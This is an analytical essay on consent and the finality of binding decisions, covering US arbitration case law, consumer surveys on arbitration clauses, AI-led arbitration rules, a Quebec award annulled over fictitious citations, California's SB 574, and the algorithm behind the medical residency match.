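In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), a doctor wanted to arbitrate against the insurer Oxford on behalf of himself and other doctors. The two sides let the arbitrator decide whether their contract allowed class arbitration, and he decided that it did. Oxford asked the courts to vacate that decision, arguing that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers.

The Supreme Court unanimously refused. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the only question for a court was whether the arbitrator had even arguably interpreted the contract, "not whether he got its meaning right or wrong" (ThinkAdvisor, 2013). A court may step in when an arbitrator "strayed from his delegated task", but not when "he performed that task poorly" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2013). She added that Oxford "chose arbitration, and it must now live with that choice", even though the justices themselves seem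 to have thought that the arbitrator had misread the contract, according to the law firm Crowell's commentary *Supreme Court OK's Arbitrator's Decision Ordering Class Arbitration*.

That answer is strong against Oxford, a company that had lawyers and had twice put the question to the arbitrator. He answered it by interpreting the contract, and Oxford had agreed to accept his interpretation.

But if awards were final only because the parties consented, courts should let parties agree to make them less final. Hall Street Associates and its tenant, the toy company Mattel, made such an agreement during a lawsuit. Hall Street wanted Mattel to pay for cleaning up polluted well water at a former manufacturing site in Oregon. They agreed to arbitrate, but required the judge to vacate any award that rested on an error of law or lacked substantial evidence. The arbitrator found for Mattel because he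 thought Oregon's drinking-water law protected human health and so was not one of the environmental laws the lease covered. The judge vacated the award as legally wrong, and the arbitrator then found for Hall Street.

In 2008 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds by contract. Justice David Souter's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, relies on the words "must grant" and on the kind of fault the Act lists, "egregious departures from the parties' agreed-upon arbitration". Souter also feared that wider review would turn arbitration into a mere prelude to a longer court case. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that Congress passed the Act to make courts enforce arbitration agreements and that the majority was refusing to enforce a reasonable one.

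If prior consent is what justifies finality, Stevens has the stronger argument. Hall Street had accepted a procedure that included review by a judge, and it might never have agreed to arbitrate without that review. The majority's reasoning is closer to Hobbes's, since it rests on the value of ending disputes. The Court still left parties free to seek wider review under state law, and it sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether the judge's power to manage his own cases could support the agreement.

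### Telling an error from a departure

Courts will enforce an award despite an error in the result, but not despite a departure from the agreed procedure. It can be hard to tell which has occurred, as a recent dispute shows.

In 2021, Minnesota businessman Michael Lindell's company offered $5 million to anyone who could prove that data he was presenting did not come from the November 2020 US election. Robert Zeidman, a software developer, signed the contest rules, which included an arbitration clause. He reported that the files contained no packet data, the form in which information travels over the internet. The contest's judges, whom Lindell's company had picked, rejected his entry. Three arbitrators unanimously awarded him the money. They reasoned that the rules required data from the election process itself, that such data would consist of packets, and that the files contained none.

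The district court found it "quite a leap" to treat packet data as the only possible election data. It inferred that the arbitrators had relied on evidence from outside the contract. Minnesota law forbids this when the wording is unambiguous, and both sides said it was. The court still confirmed the award because the arbitrators were at least arguably interpreting the rules.

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed this in July 2025. In *Robert Zeidman v. Lindell Management LLC*, Judge Loken (2025) held that the arbitrators had in effect amended the contract by adding a requirement about the form of the data, and that they had identified the Minnesota rule on outside evidence and then ignored it. "Fair or not," Loken wrote, neither the arbitrators nor the court could modify the agreed terms.

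Both courts had found the same flaw. The award should stand if the arbitrators' task was to interpret the rules and they did it badly, but not if their task was to apply the plain words of the rules under Minnesota law and they did something else. A court can describe almost any serious error of interpretation as a failure to do the assigned task, but it then has to judge the interpretation, which is not a court's job under *Oxford Health*. Yet a court that never did this would have to enforce an award from arbitrators who invented a new contract and called it interpretation.

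Many courts handle the most extreme cases under a doctrine called manifest disregard of the law. J.P. Duffy, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), calls it a fail-safe against an arbitrator who decides to "totally ignore what the law says". The law firm Fredrikson counts six federal appeals courts that apply the doctrine and three that reject it. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zeidman's appeal in January 2026, so the disagreement remains. Troutman's *The Supreme Court Again Declines to Clarify ‘Manifest Disregard’ as a Standard* (2026) advises parties to check where their clause seats the arbitration, because the courts there will decide how much review the loser gets. Two firms whose clauses differ only in location, one naming Minneapolis and the other Houston, have accepted different degrees of finality, perhaps without knowing it.

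A departure should be easier to recognize when an arbitrator decides a claim that nobody raised, but judges can disagree even about whether that happened. Mealey's' *High Court Seeks Response On Arbitration Award Vacatur Concerning Severance* (2026) describes an award that an appeals court refused to restore, by two votes to one, because the majority concluded that the claimant, who had represented himself, had never raised the discrimination claim at issue. What appears to be the same case settled in April 2026, so the Supreme Court did not rule on it (Simson, *Settlement Ends High Court Fight Over Arbitration Deference*, 2026).

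### Clauses that nobody negotiated

Hall Street and Mattel wrote their own terms for a dispute they already had. Most people who accept arbitration do so by opening an account or starting a job. Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, cites estimates that 81 per cent of Fortune 100 companies' consumer contracts contain an arbitration clause and that such clauses cover about 60 million non-union American workers.

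Sovern and colleagues tested how well consumers understand these clauses by showing 668 people, roughly representative of American adults, a seven-page credit card contract. Its arbitration clause was shorter and slightly more readable than average, and was printed in bold, with the key waivers in italic capitals. Only 43 per cent noticed that the contract required arbitration, and 61 per cent of those thought they could still have a court decide a large dispute. Fewer than 9 per cent knew both that the clause was there and that it would keep them out of court. Of the 663 people who answered all eight questions about arbitration, two answered all of them correctly and 117 answered none correctly. 303 respondents said they had never accepted an arbitration clause themselves, but 264 of them had at least one account with such a clause.

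The survey got part of its funding from an endowment of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group whose members have an interest in keeping claims in court. But *What do consumers understand about predispute arbitration agreements?* (Sommers, 2024) reports similar results from a preregistered survey of 1,075 adults. Participants saw a real 28-page bank agreement, and half left the page within 33 seconds. Sommers then asked them what they could do if they had a costly dispute with the bank.

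| Option | Thought they had it | Knew they did not | Unsure or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a court decide | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Have a jury trial | 48% | 22% | 31% |
| Join a class action | 60% | 14% | 25% |
| Appeal a legal error to another arbitrator | 62% | 7% | 31% |
| Start again in court after a legal error | 35% | 21% | 44% |

The last two rows concern the rule in *Oxford Health*. Only 4.9 per cent of respondents knew that they could do neither. People may read more carefully when their own money is at stake, though Sommers cites evidence that, outside surveys too, very few people read such contracts in full.

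Some courts have answered that consumers choose freely if the contract lets them opt out. The bank's agreement let customers opt out by calling or visiting within sixty days, but only 18 per cent of Sommers's respondents knew that they could open an account without accepting arbitration. Sommers also cites a 2015 study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, which found opt-outs in 27.3 per cent of credit card arbitration agreements. Only 0.3 per cent of consumers thought they had been offered one, and none had used it.

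On Stone and Mittelstadt's account of informed consent, the second premise of the argument from prior consent fails for nearly everyone who accepts such a clause. Contract law does bind people to many other terms they have not read, such as late fees and warranty limits, but an arbitration clause is more serious than most of these because it also determines who will hear complaints about them.

### What consumers might get in return

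Defenders argue that arbitration costs less than a lawsuit and so helps people with small claims. Horton cites the Supreme Court's remark in a 1995 case that someone complaining about a product may need a cheaper alternative to litigation. Companies that spend less on disputes could also charge lower prices. In Posner's view, a lower price compensates the customer in advance for the risk of a bad award.

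Critics argue that a company may use the same arbitrators many times and usually pays their fees, while a customer appears once. An arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to favour the company.

Opinion surveys do not show whether arbitrators decide correctly or whether prices fall. Sovern and colleagues mention several industry-funded studies in which solid majorities of participants were satisfied with arbitration, but most of those participants had chosen to arbitrate. In a 2012 survey of 603 people with checking accounts, commissioned by the Pew Charitable Trusts, 68 per cent wanted a choice between arbitration and court, and 88 per cent disliked the lack of judicial review.

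Sommers's results weaken the argument that customers knowingly accept arbitration clauses in exchange for lower prices. In that survey, 93 per cent said they had never chosen a product or service based on its arbitration clause. Competition might still force companies to pass on their savings. But if customers ignore the clause, they have not judged whether the saving is worth the rights they give up, and a company that offered a fairer clause would gain little business from it.

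### Letting the claimant choose later

Congress has made an exception for disputes over sexual harassment and sexual assault. Under an Act of March 2022, now in the U.S. Code (2023), a person who alleges either can refuse to be bound in that case by an arbitration clause, or a clause barring joint claims, signed before the dispute.

Under the Act, a worker who prefers the privacy of arbitration can still choose it, and the employer cannot opt out. She effectively consents at the interim stage, when she knows what happened to her but not who will win, rather than on the day she was hired, when harassment may have seemed unlikely.

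The economics of early signing suggests that claimants will leave arbitration whenever they expect to do better in court, so the employer can no longer count on the savings from a binding clause. That is a good objection to releasing a party to the violin agreement, because both parties accounted for the chance of losing when they agreed to its terms. It is a weaker objection to releasing a worker who did not notice the clause. The Act is also narrow, so a worker whose only complaint is about unpaid wages remains bound.

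### When the company wanted to leave

The legal scholar Judith Resnik, whom Sommers quotes, has described the "mass production of arbitration clauses without a mass of arbitrations". In 2019, however, couriers for the delivery company DoorDash filed for arbitration in large numbers. Their contract required them to arbitrate individually with the American Arbitration Association, even over whether they were employees, and to give up class actions. The association's rules set a filing fee of $300 for each worker and $1,900 for the company.

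Lawyers filed 6,250 individual claims that August and September, and the couriers paid more than $1.2 million in fees. DoorDash refused to pay its share of nearly $12 million, saying that the filings were significantly deficient, and the association closed the files. DoorDash then began asking couriers to accept a new contract when they signed in for work. The contract named a different arbitration body, and DoorDash's law firm had commented on drafts of that body's new rules for mass claims. DoorDash later told the court that couriers could opt out of the change. It also asked the court to wait for a class settlement in another case. DoorDash had earlier tried to get that case dismissed, arguing that the couriers had to arbitrate.

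In February 2020 Judge William Alsup, in *Terrell Abernathy, et al. v. DoorDash, Inc*, ordered the company to immediately arbitrate with the 5,010 couriers who had sworn they clicked through the agreement. He refused the same order for 869 others who had not shown they had an agreement. Alsup wrote that DoorDash "now blanches at the cost of the filing fees it agreed to pay" and called its position hypocrisy.

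DoorDash had a much weaker complaint than most losers in arbitration. It had written the clause, and its lawyers could have multiplied $1,900 by the number of its couriers. It had apparently expected few of them to file claims, but misjudging a risk does not make an agreement defective. Alsup did not ask whether the couriers had understood the clause. He did not need to, because their poor consent might have given them a reason to escape the agreement but would not have given DoorDash one.

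A California law that took effect in January 2020, too late for this case, covers such refusals. If the company that drafted the clause does not pay its fees within 30 days of the due date, it loses the right to insist on arbitration, and the worker or consumer may go to court. This gives companies that want to keep their clauses a strong reason to make each arbitration cheaper, and Horton expects some to try replacing the arbitrator with an AI system.

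## AI arbitrators: one set of rules, one annulled award and one ban

The American Arbitration Association, the body DoorDash had named in its contract with couriers, began offering arbitration led by an AI system in November 2025. Both parties must agree to it, and a human arbitrator signs the award. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an award because the arbitrator had apparently let AI do his work without the parties' agreement. Five months later California barred arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, with no stated exception for parties who want them to.

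### How a case runs under the Association's rules

Suppose a roofer claims that a builder owes her $60,000. Their contract sends disputes to the Association but does not mention AI. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in the version of 18 February, the case could go as follows:

1. The roofer files online, agrees to the AI rules and pays $2,500, which covers the Association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay.
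2. The builder has ten business days to agree as well. If he declines, the Association refunds her money and moves the case to its ordinary procedure.
3. Each side files its arguments and evidence in writing. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider nothing else.
4. The AI summarizes each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties can check the summaries and comment on them.
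5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
6. A human arbitrator, whom the AI has picked from the Association's roster, approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the result.

Either party can object to the human arbitrator on grounds such as bias, and the Association will then replace that person. After the award is issued, the arbitrator can correct clerical, typographical and calculation errors but cannot reconsider the decision.

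Under Rule R-2(c), by choosing this process, "both parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews, revises if necessary and finalizes. Few arbitration clauses are so specific about who will do what. *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's page for prospective users, says that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". Both statements can be true, but the tool still makes a preliminary decision, and the weight of that decision depends on how closely the human arbitrator examines it.

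Before the AI drafts the award, the human arbitrator can steer it by editing its summary of the key issues and then commenting on its analysis of each one, according to the same page. But the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. An arbitrator who agrees with the draft only has to sign it, while one who disagrees may have to write a new award in the days left.

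The parties would struggle to find out which of these had happened. They never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft, and rule R-12 bars them from calling the arbitrator or the Association's staff to testify in court. If the builder loses and suspects that the arbitrator signed the draft unread, he has a good complaint in principle, because he agreed to a human review, but he may be unable to prove it unless the award contains an obvious mistake.

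### Agreeing once the dispute exists

The builder in this example consents at the interim stage. He knows whether the roof leaks and what he has paid, but not how the AI will decide. He is like a worker who can choose between arbitration and court after she has been harassed, except that here either side can refuse. If he agrees, he cannot easily claim later that he missed a clause on page 20 of a contract he signed years before.

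Parties can agree to the AI through a clause in the original contract as well as after a dispute arises, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm commentary. It is less clear what happens if a builder signs such a clause but then declines the AI in the ten-day window. The rule on refusals makes no exception for him, so the Association would apparently move the case to its ordinary procedure, but the roofer might ask a court to enforce the clause.

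People who sign early also know less about what they are accepting. The rules that apply are the ones in force on the day of filing, and only the Association may interpret them. Two firms that put the AI rules in a contract in 2026 and have a dispute in 2030 will have agreed to whatever rules the Association has written by then, which might specify a different model or give the human arbitrator a smaller role.

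Under rule R-13, parties can agree at the start that the award will be advisory and will not bind them. Neither may then cite it as evidence in another case, and no court may enter it as a judgment unless they agree otherwise. An advisory award can help the parties settle, and it lets them try the procedure without having to accept a loss.

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) also launched a Resolution Simulator for construction disputes. One party submits its documents and gets a simulated decision based on the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator's. Suppose the builder tries it and learns that he would probably have to pay $50,000, while his lawyer expects a human arbitrator to award $30,000. He will decline the AI unless it saves him enough time and money to make up the difference. The simulator uses only one side's documents, so its forecasts must often be wrong.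 But as they improve, each party's consent will depend more on the result it expects, and it will be harder to find two parties who both want the AI.

### Who has used it

The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. The Association had trained it on its own past construction awards. Quinn Emanuel still described it as a construction tool in May 2026, but the Association's page now also offers it for documents-only commercial cases. The Association expects it to take on consumer and employment disputes eventually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

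Demand is hard to judge. In a January *Wall Street Journal* report, Bridget McCormack, the Association's chief executive, said people had flooded the organization with requests to use the tool. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 574* (2026), quotes the report at length. But Quinn Emanuel reports that by March the AI Arbitrator had not produced any awards, partly because both parties must consent. Both accounts can be true, because one party can make a request alone.

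On its page, the Association reports "early results" of resolution times 20 to 25 per cent shorter and costs at least 35 per cent lower, but doesn't give the number of cases. Quinn Emanuel's article gives almost the same percentages but also reports that there had been no awards, so the figures may come from tests or projections. In February the Association gave Bloomberg a more ambitious estimate of 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a cut of 40 to 50 per cent. The rules allow a slower pace, with at least 45 business days between filing and award if both sides use all their time, not counting the feedback stage.

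### An award built on cases that did not exist

The parties had not agreed to the use of AI in the dispute behind *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court case. Osman, a company that provides residential care for adults, sought about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period when Osman had beds available but no residents. The national agreement between its trade association and the health ministry gave providers 90 days to file a written notice of disagreement. If that did not settle the matter, the parties would jointly choose an arbitrator from a list of ten.

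The authority had refused to pay in 2021, and the trade association sent its notice in August 2024. The parties chose the lawyer Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator. He heard them for half a day in July 2025. A month later, he dismissed the claim because the notice had come too late. Osman and the association asked the court to annul the award on two grounds.

They first argued that the award was contrary to public policy, because Quebec's civil code forbids people to agree on a limitation period other than the one the law provides, which is three years for breach of contract. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A court reviewing an award may not correct errors of law, even errors about a rule of public policy, and may intervene only if the result is irreconcilable with fundamental principles. He also thought the 90-day limit was not a limitation period, because it governed the notice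 required before a claim. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a similar 120-day notice clause against a building contractor. So far, Osman had no remedy for an award that might be wrong, like the insurer in *Oxford Health*.

The other ground was that the arbitration had not followed the agreed procedure. Jeanniot had cited one article and four decisions in support of his own reasoning. Nobody could find the article, and none of the decisions existed. Three of the decisions were cited as court judgments, but their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Jeanniot had cited the fourth for a 30-day limit in a contract, but its closest real counterpart concerned a 30-day limit in the labour code. The award's other references appeared only in his summary of the parties' arguments.

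The agreement did not mention AI, so Sheehan had to explain why using it would breach the procedure. He reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and integrity are entitled to expect that the same person will decide. Deciding includes writing the reasons, because a judge often realizes that a first impression was mistaken only when trying to justify it. The secrecy of an arbitrator's deliberations is also meant to ensure that the award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion. An arbitrator may use clerks, research assistants and translation tools, provided the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasons.

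Under Quebec law, a breach justifies annulment only if it is serious, and the court must weigh its effect on the integrity of the arbitration and on the award. Sheehan found that the invented decisions were central to the reasoning, so a party could reasonably believe that Jeanniot would have reconsidered if he had checked them more thoroughly. The court therefore annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

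The weakest step in the reasoning is the inference from false citations to delegation. The judgment cites no direct evidence of how Jeanniot wrote the award, and the health authority argued that the court needed an expert before it could conclude that he had used AI. Sheehan replied that a balance of probabilities was enough, and that the fictitious authorities made it "inevitable" to conclude that Jeanniot had delegated his authority. But an arbitrator might decide a case himself, ask a chatbot for authorities to support the decision and neglect to check them. The parties would then have received his decision, though a careless one. Sheehan's point about writing reasons partly answers this objection, since an arbitrator who had looked for those cases would have found nothing and might have had to reconsider.

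It is also uncertain whether the breach changed the result. Sheehan had himself cited a real judgment that supported the same outcome as the award, but a different arbitrator had reached the opposite conclusion in a dispute that raised the same issue. The new arbitrator may well dismiss Osman's claim again, but this time the decision would come from someone Osman had helped to choose and who had presumably read the cases.

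Sheehan added that an award need not be annulled whenever an arbitrator uses AI or cites something wrongly, since the use might be minimal or concern a less significant issue. No court seems to have annulled an award drafted by AI before, according to *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog. The Quebec provision closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, so courts elsewhere may find the reasoning useful.

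If Osman and the authority had adopted a rule like R-2(c), an AI draft would have been part of the agreed procedure. Osman would then have had to show that the human arbitrator failed to review it, and five untraceable legal authorities would have been good evidence of that.

### The question an American court did not reach

A losing party in the United States with the same complaint might do worse. The Federal Arbitration Act does not list a departure from the agreed procedure as a separate ground for vacating an award, so the party would have to argue that the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties had granted or was guilty of misconduct. David Horton, the law professor who wrote *Forced Robot Arbitration*, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted a hallucinated citation alone "would be enough".

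*LaPaglia v. Valve* might have tested whether an arbitrator who hands the decision to a chatbot exceeds the arbitrator's powers. LaPaglia, who had a dispute with the video-game company Valve, accused an arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association of using ChatGPT to decide it and of combining claims without consent. In December 2025 a federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the arbitrator had exceeded those powers. The case raised no federal question, and the sum at stake was below the $75,000 that federal courts require when they hear a case because the parties come from different states. The consumers and workers whose claims are most likely to go to a cheap AI process may often face the same obstacle, though they can still try a state court.

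### What California prohibited

California's legislature acted before the courts had settled the matter. The governor signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, after the Assembly had passed it by 75 votes to none. Besides rules on lawyers' use of AI and on the State Bar's certification of arbitration and mediation providers, the law adds section 1282.1 to the state's Code of Civil Procedure. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) has three parts:

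- Subdivision (a) preserves an arbitrator's existing duties of neutrality, competence and diligence.
- Subdivision (b) forbids an arbitrator to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. It also forbids relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without telling the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, letting them comment.
- Subdivision (c) defines generative AI as a system that can produce synthetic content, such as text or images, emulating its training data.

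The definition leaves out many optimization programs. A program that scores each possible settlement against a formula and picks the one with the highest score does not generate text that imitates anything. An arbitrator who let such a program choose the award would be delegating the decision just as completely, but would not breach this section, though they might breach other duties.

The law has no urgency clause and sets no starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's general rule. Section 1282.1 has no transitional provision for arbitrations already under way and no penalty for breach. A party who wanted to overturn an award because of a breach would presumably have to argue that the arbitrator had exceeded their powers.

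The section also has no provision on waiver. Under the general rule in section 3513 of California's Civil Code, people may waive a law meant solely for their own benefit but may not contract out of one established for a public reason. Two parties who wanted an AI decision could argue that the ban exists solely to protect them, so they may waive it. The wording of neighbouring sections weakens that argument. Sections 1282 and 1282.2, on appointing arbitrators and running hearings, expressly apply unless the arbitration agreement provides otherwise, and the legislature did not include that exception in 1282.1. A court could accept or reject the argument, but parties who need certainty should assume that they cannot waive the ban.

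### Whether the Association's product breaks the law

The Association opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, and warned that such safeguards might impede responsible uses of AI. The longer version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July would have stopped arbitrators from giving AI any task that could influence a procedural or substantive decision. An AI summary of the roofer's evidence can influence the decision, so this wording would have covered most of what the AI Arbitrator does.

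The legislature later dropped the sentence, so the Association can argue that the legislature meant to allow AI assistance. But the committee had described the longer list as "various synonyms for 'delegate'". On that view, removing the synonyms did not narrow the law.

The remaining words are difficult for the Association because its own consent clause has the AI make a preliminary decision, which sounds like part of a decision-making process. The Association can answer that an arbitrator who is free to rewrite every line has not delegated anything, much as a judge does not delegate a ruling by asking a clerk for a draft. Sheehan accepted help from clerks for the same reason. This defence would be stronger if arbitrators reached their own view before they saw the AI's preliminary decision.

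A more literal defence is that the section applies only to arbitrators who delegate. In the roofer's case the arbitrator delegates nothing, because the roofer and the builder gave the AI its task when they accepted the rules. If that is right, the ban still covers an arbitrator who uses AI unasked, like the one in Quebec, but not a process the parties agreed to. Oddly, it might also allow an arbitration with no human arbitrator, since no one would be delegating. A court could avoid this by holding that only a human can be an arbitrator, but section 1282.1 does not address the point.

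### Awards with no human at all

Michael Broyde and Yiyang Mei argued in *Don't Kill the Baby* (2024) that the Federal Arbitration Act already lets parties choose an AI arbitrator by contract. The legal scholar Imre Szalai also thinks courts would enforce such an agreement. The makers of Arbitrus.ai agree, but they have a commercial interest because they sell a system that decides disputes without a human arbitrator.

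The text of the Act gives them a good deal of support. It requires courts to follow whatever appointment method the parties chose, and it doesn't define "arbitrator". Posner, by then a federal judge, wrote in a 1994 case that parties could agree to almost any procedure short of trial by battle or ordeal or, "more doubtfully", a panel of three monkeys.

Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, is less sure, and considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award. She told Bloomberg Government that the Act basically requires courts to enforce agreements and awards according to their terms, but that Congress was certainly not thinking about robots in 1925. Parts of the Act seem to be written for human arbitrators. For instance, arbitrators can summon witnesses over their own signatures, and courts can vacate an award for an arbitrator's corruption or misbehaviour.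 Supporters can reply that a case decided on documents needs no summons, and that a program is in effect partial if one side has secretly adjusted it in its own favour.

A company could pay someone to sign a thousand machine awards a day without reading them. A human signature makes a difference only if the person has the time and authority to refuse to sign. The difference between a machine-only award and one from the Association's process is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends heavily on those five business days.

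Even if a court ruled that a machine's decision was not an arbitration award, the parties might still have made an ordinary contract to abide by it. The winner would then have to sue for breach instead of using the Act's short route to a judgment.

Horton worries most about people who never chose an AI arbitrator. Arguments for machine-only arbitration start from two parties who want it, but a bank or an employer could put it in a standard contract. Customers who overlook an arbitration clause would hardly notice that they had also given up a human arbitrator. A company with thousands of disputes could also learn how a particular model responds to different kinds of evidence, while each customer would use it only once.

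Much of the force of the couriers' small claims against DoorDash came from the filing fees that the company refused to pay. A program that decided each claim for a few dollars would have removed the pressure on DoorDash to settle, but it would also have given every courier a decision within weeks, which none of them got from the Association.

### Whether the ban protects consent

The Quebec court protected the parties' consent by refusing to let them be bound by anything other than the person they had chosen. California's section does the same for parties whose clause does not mention AI. It takes nothing from those who agreed to a human decision, and it protects their consent because they don't have to guess whether their arbitrator will use a chatbot.

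If parties cannot waive the section, it applies even to those who have agreed to let an AI decide. The roofer and the builder both accepted the AI rules after their dispute arose, when they knew what it was about and could still have had an ordinary arbitration. Overriding that choice needs a reason other than respect for consent. A bank customer who never noticed the clause made no such choice, so the ban does not override one. A narrower law could distinguish the two cases by letting an AI decide only if both parties agree after their dispute arises, which is roughly what the Association's refusal step already achieves.

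One possible reason for a complete ban is that the state enforces awards and may have its own view of which ones it is willing to enforce. Sheehan gave a related warning that people might lose confidence in justice if they believed an opaque machine had made a decision. Federal law has also never let parties design every part of their arbitration, as Hall Street v. Mattel shows. But it limits what states may forbid, too. Horton expects a categorical state ban to be challenged on the ground that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides it, unless the Supreme Court first decides that the Act itself rules out automated arbitration.

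The bill's author, Senator Thomas Umberg, justified it on grounds of accuracy, writing that AI is "far from perfect". In support, the committee's analysis cites a researcher's count of 1,641 legal decisions involving AI-generated falsehoods, most often fake citations, and an account of language models that uses GPT-4, a model from 2023, as its example. Those failures justify a duty to check what a model produces, but they are a poor basis for a rule that would apply equally to a model that made fewer mistakes than the available human arbitrators. Human arbitrators also make mistakes, and American courts hold losers to those mistakes because the losers agreed to let the arbitrators decide. If that is a good reason, it also applies to two informed parties who agreed to let a machine decide.

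## Doctors and pupils matched by the same algorithm

Most new doctors in the United States let an algorithm decide which hospital will train them, and they promise beforehand to take the job it assigns. In 2015 Amsterdam used the same kind of algorithm to place children in secondary schools, after their parents had signed a declaration accepting the procedure. Some of those parents later went to court because the rules did not allow their children to trade places.

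### How deferred acceptance works

The algorithm is called deferred acceptance. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published it in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962). Each applicant lists hospitals in order of preference, and each hospital ranks the applicants. In the version where applicants propose, the program works as follows:

1. Every applicant proposes to the first hospital on their list.
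2. Each hospital provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the others.
3. Every rejected applicant proposes to the next hospital on their list. That hospital compares the newcomers with the people it is holding and keeps the ones it ranks highest, so it may now reject someone it held before.
4. When no rejected applicant has a hospital left to try, the provisional places become final.

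The result is a stable matching, in which no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Suppose Ana prefers City Hospital to the job she received. She must have already proposed to City, and City must have rejected her because it had filled its places with people it ranked higher. Since then, City can only have replaced those people with others it ranked higher still, so it has no reason to take her now.

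Stability therefore removes one common reason for breaking an agreement. In the violin sale, a party could often do better by walking away. Ana may be as disappointed as the losing buyer, but no hospital she would rather work at wants to replace one of its recruits with her.

The procedure is also strategy-proof for applicants, which means that none of them can gain by misreporting their preferences. Hospitals hold places only provisionally, so an applicant who tries a popular hospital first and fails is at no disadvantage when she reaches her second choice.

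Under Amsterdam's earlier system, pupils applied to one school, and those who lost its lottery could choose only among schools that still had room. It could therefore be safer to apply to a less popular school from the start. *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (de Haan, Gautier and colleagues, 2015) used a survey of pupils' real preferences in 2013 and found that around 8 per cent had applied to a school other than their favourite.

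Honest ranking is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for the side that proposes. The economist Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can guarantee this for both applicants and hospitals.

### A job that neither side may refuse

The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) runs the American match. Applicants and hospitals interview each other over the winter, submit their lists, and learn the results in March. Under the participation agreement, a hospital that lists an applicant promises to offer her a post if the algorithm matches them, and she promises to accept it and start work in good faith.

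The NRMP can bar an applicant who breaks this promise from taking a post at any participating institution for a year. It can also exclude her from later matches for one to three years, or permanently, and mark her record so that hospitals know what she did. Hospitals that break the agreement also risk exclusion and a public record of the violation.

A doctor and a hospital cannot release each other from a match, even if both regret it. They have to ask the NRMP for a waiver, for example on grounds of serious hardship. This prevents the joint renegotiation that can, in theory, undermine a procedure. The rule is needed even though the match is stable, because preferences change between March and the summer, when the jobs begin. A hospital may hear of a stronger candidate, or a doctor's partner may find work in another city.

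Applicants understand this agreement much better than consumers understand an arbitration clause. They spend months preparing their lists, and everyone around them knows that the result is binding. Their consent is weaker in another respect, because an applicant who refuses to sign gives up most of the jobs in the profession. A doctor needs residency training for a full licence, and since 2013 participating programmes have had to fill all their places through the match or another national scheme.

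### Why stable schemes lasted

Before the match, hospitals competed for students by making offers earlier and earlier. By the mid-1940s some students were accepting jobs about two years before they graduated. Medical schools then agreed to withhold references until a fixed date, and hospitals responded with offers that expired within hours.

The organizers of the first match, in 1952, proposed an algorithm that could leave students worse off for listing a hospital they were unlikely to get. Students objected, and the organizers replaced it before the match took place. Roth showed in 1984 that the replacement was equivalent to deferred acceptance with hospitals proposing. The organizers had adopted it ten years before Gale and Shapley's paper on deferred acceptance. In the early years about 95 per cent of eligible students and hospitals joined voluntarily.

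Britain provided a rough test of whether stability explained this success. In the 1960s several regions and medical schools introduced their own algorithms for assigning new doctors. Of the eight that Roth examined in *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry-Level Labor Markets* (1991), both stable ones lasted and four of the six unstable ones collapsed.

Newcastle's scheme was among those that failed. It multiplied the rank a student gave a post by the rank the post's consultant gave the student, and filled the posts with the lowest products first. Students and consultants learned to agree on a job privately and then list each other first. They had all accepted the scheme and did not openly break its rules, but the algorithm soon did little more than record deals they had already made.

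The two unstable schemes that survived, at Cambridge and the London Hospital, each served a single medical school. Roth suggested that people there knew one another well enough for social pressure to deter private deals. Because there were only eight schemes and they differed in other ways, John Kagel and Roth later ran a laboratory experiment in which the algorithm was the main difference. Participants made fewer costly early deals after the experimenters introduced deferred acceptance, but not after they introduced Newcastle's algorithm.

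### Which side the algorithm favoured

A market can have more than one stable matching. Suppose Ana prefers City Hospital to Valley Hospital, and Ben prefers Valley to City. City ranks Ben above Ana, and Valley ranks Ana above Ben. If the applicants propose, Ana goes to City and Ben to Valley, and both get their first choice. If the hospitals propose, City gets Ben and Valley gets Ana, so each hospital gets its first choice and each applicant gets their second. Both matchings are stable. In simple markets like this one, the side that proposes always gets the stable matching that is best for all its members and worst for the other side.

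In the mid-1990s, medical students and the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the American match favoured hospitals. The NRMP commissioned Roth to design a new algorithm, in which applicants propose, and first used it in 1998. This algorithm is more complicated than the one described above, partly because couples can submit joint lists to find jobs near each other, in which case a stable matching may not exist.

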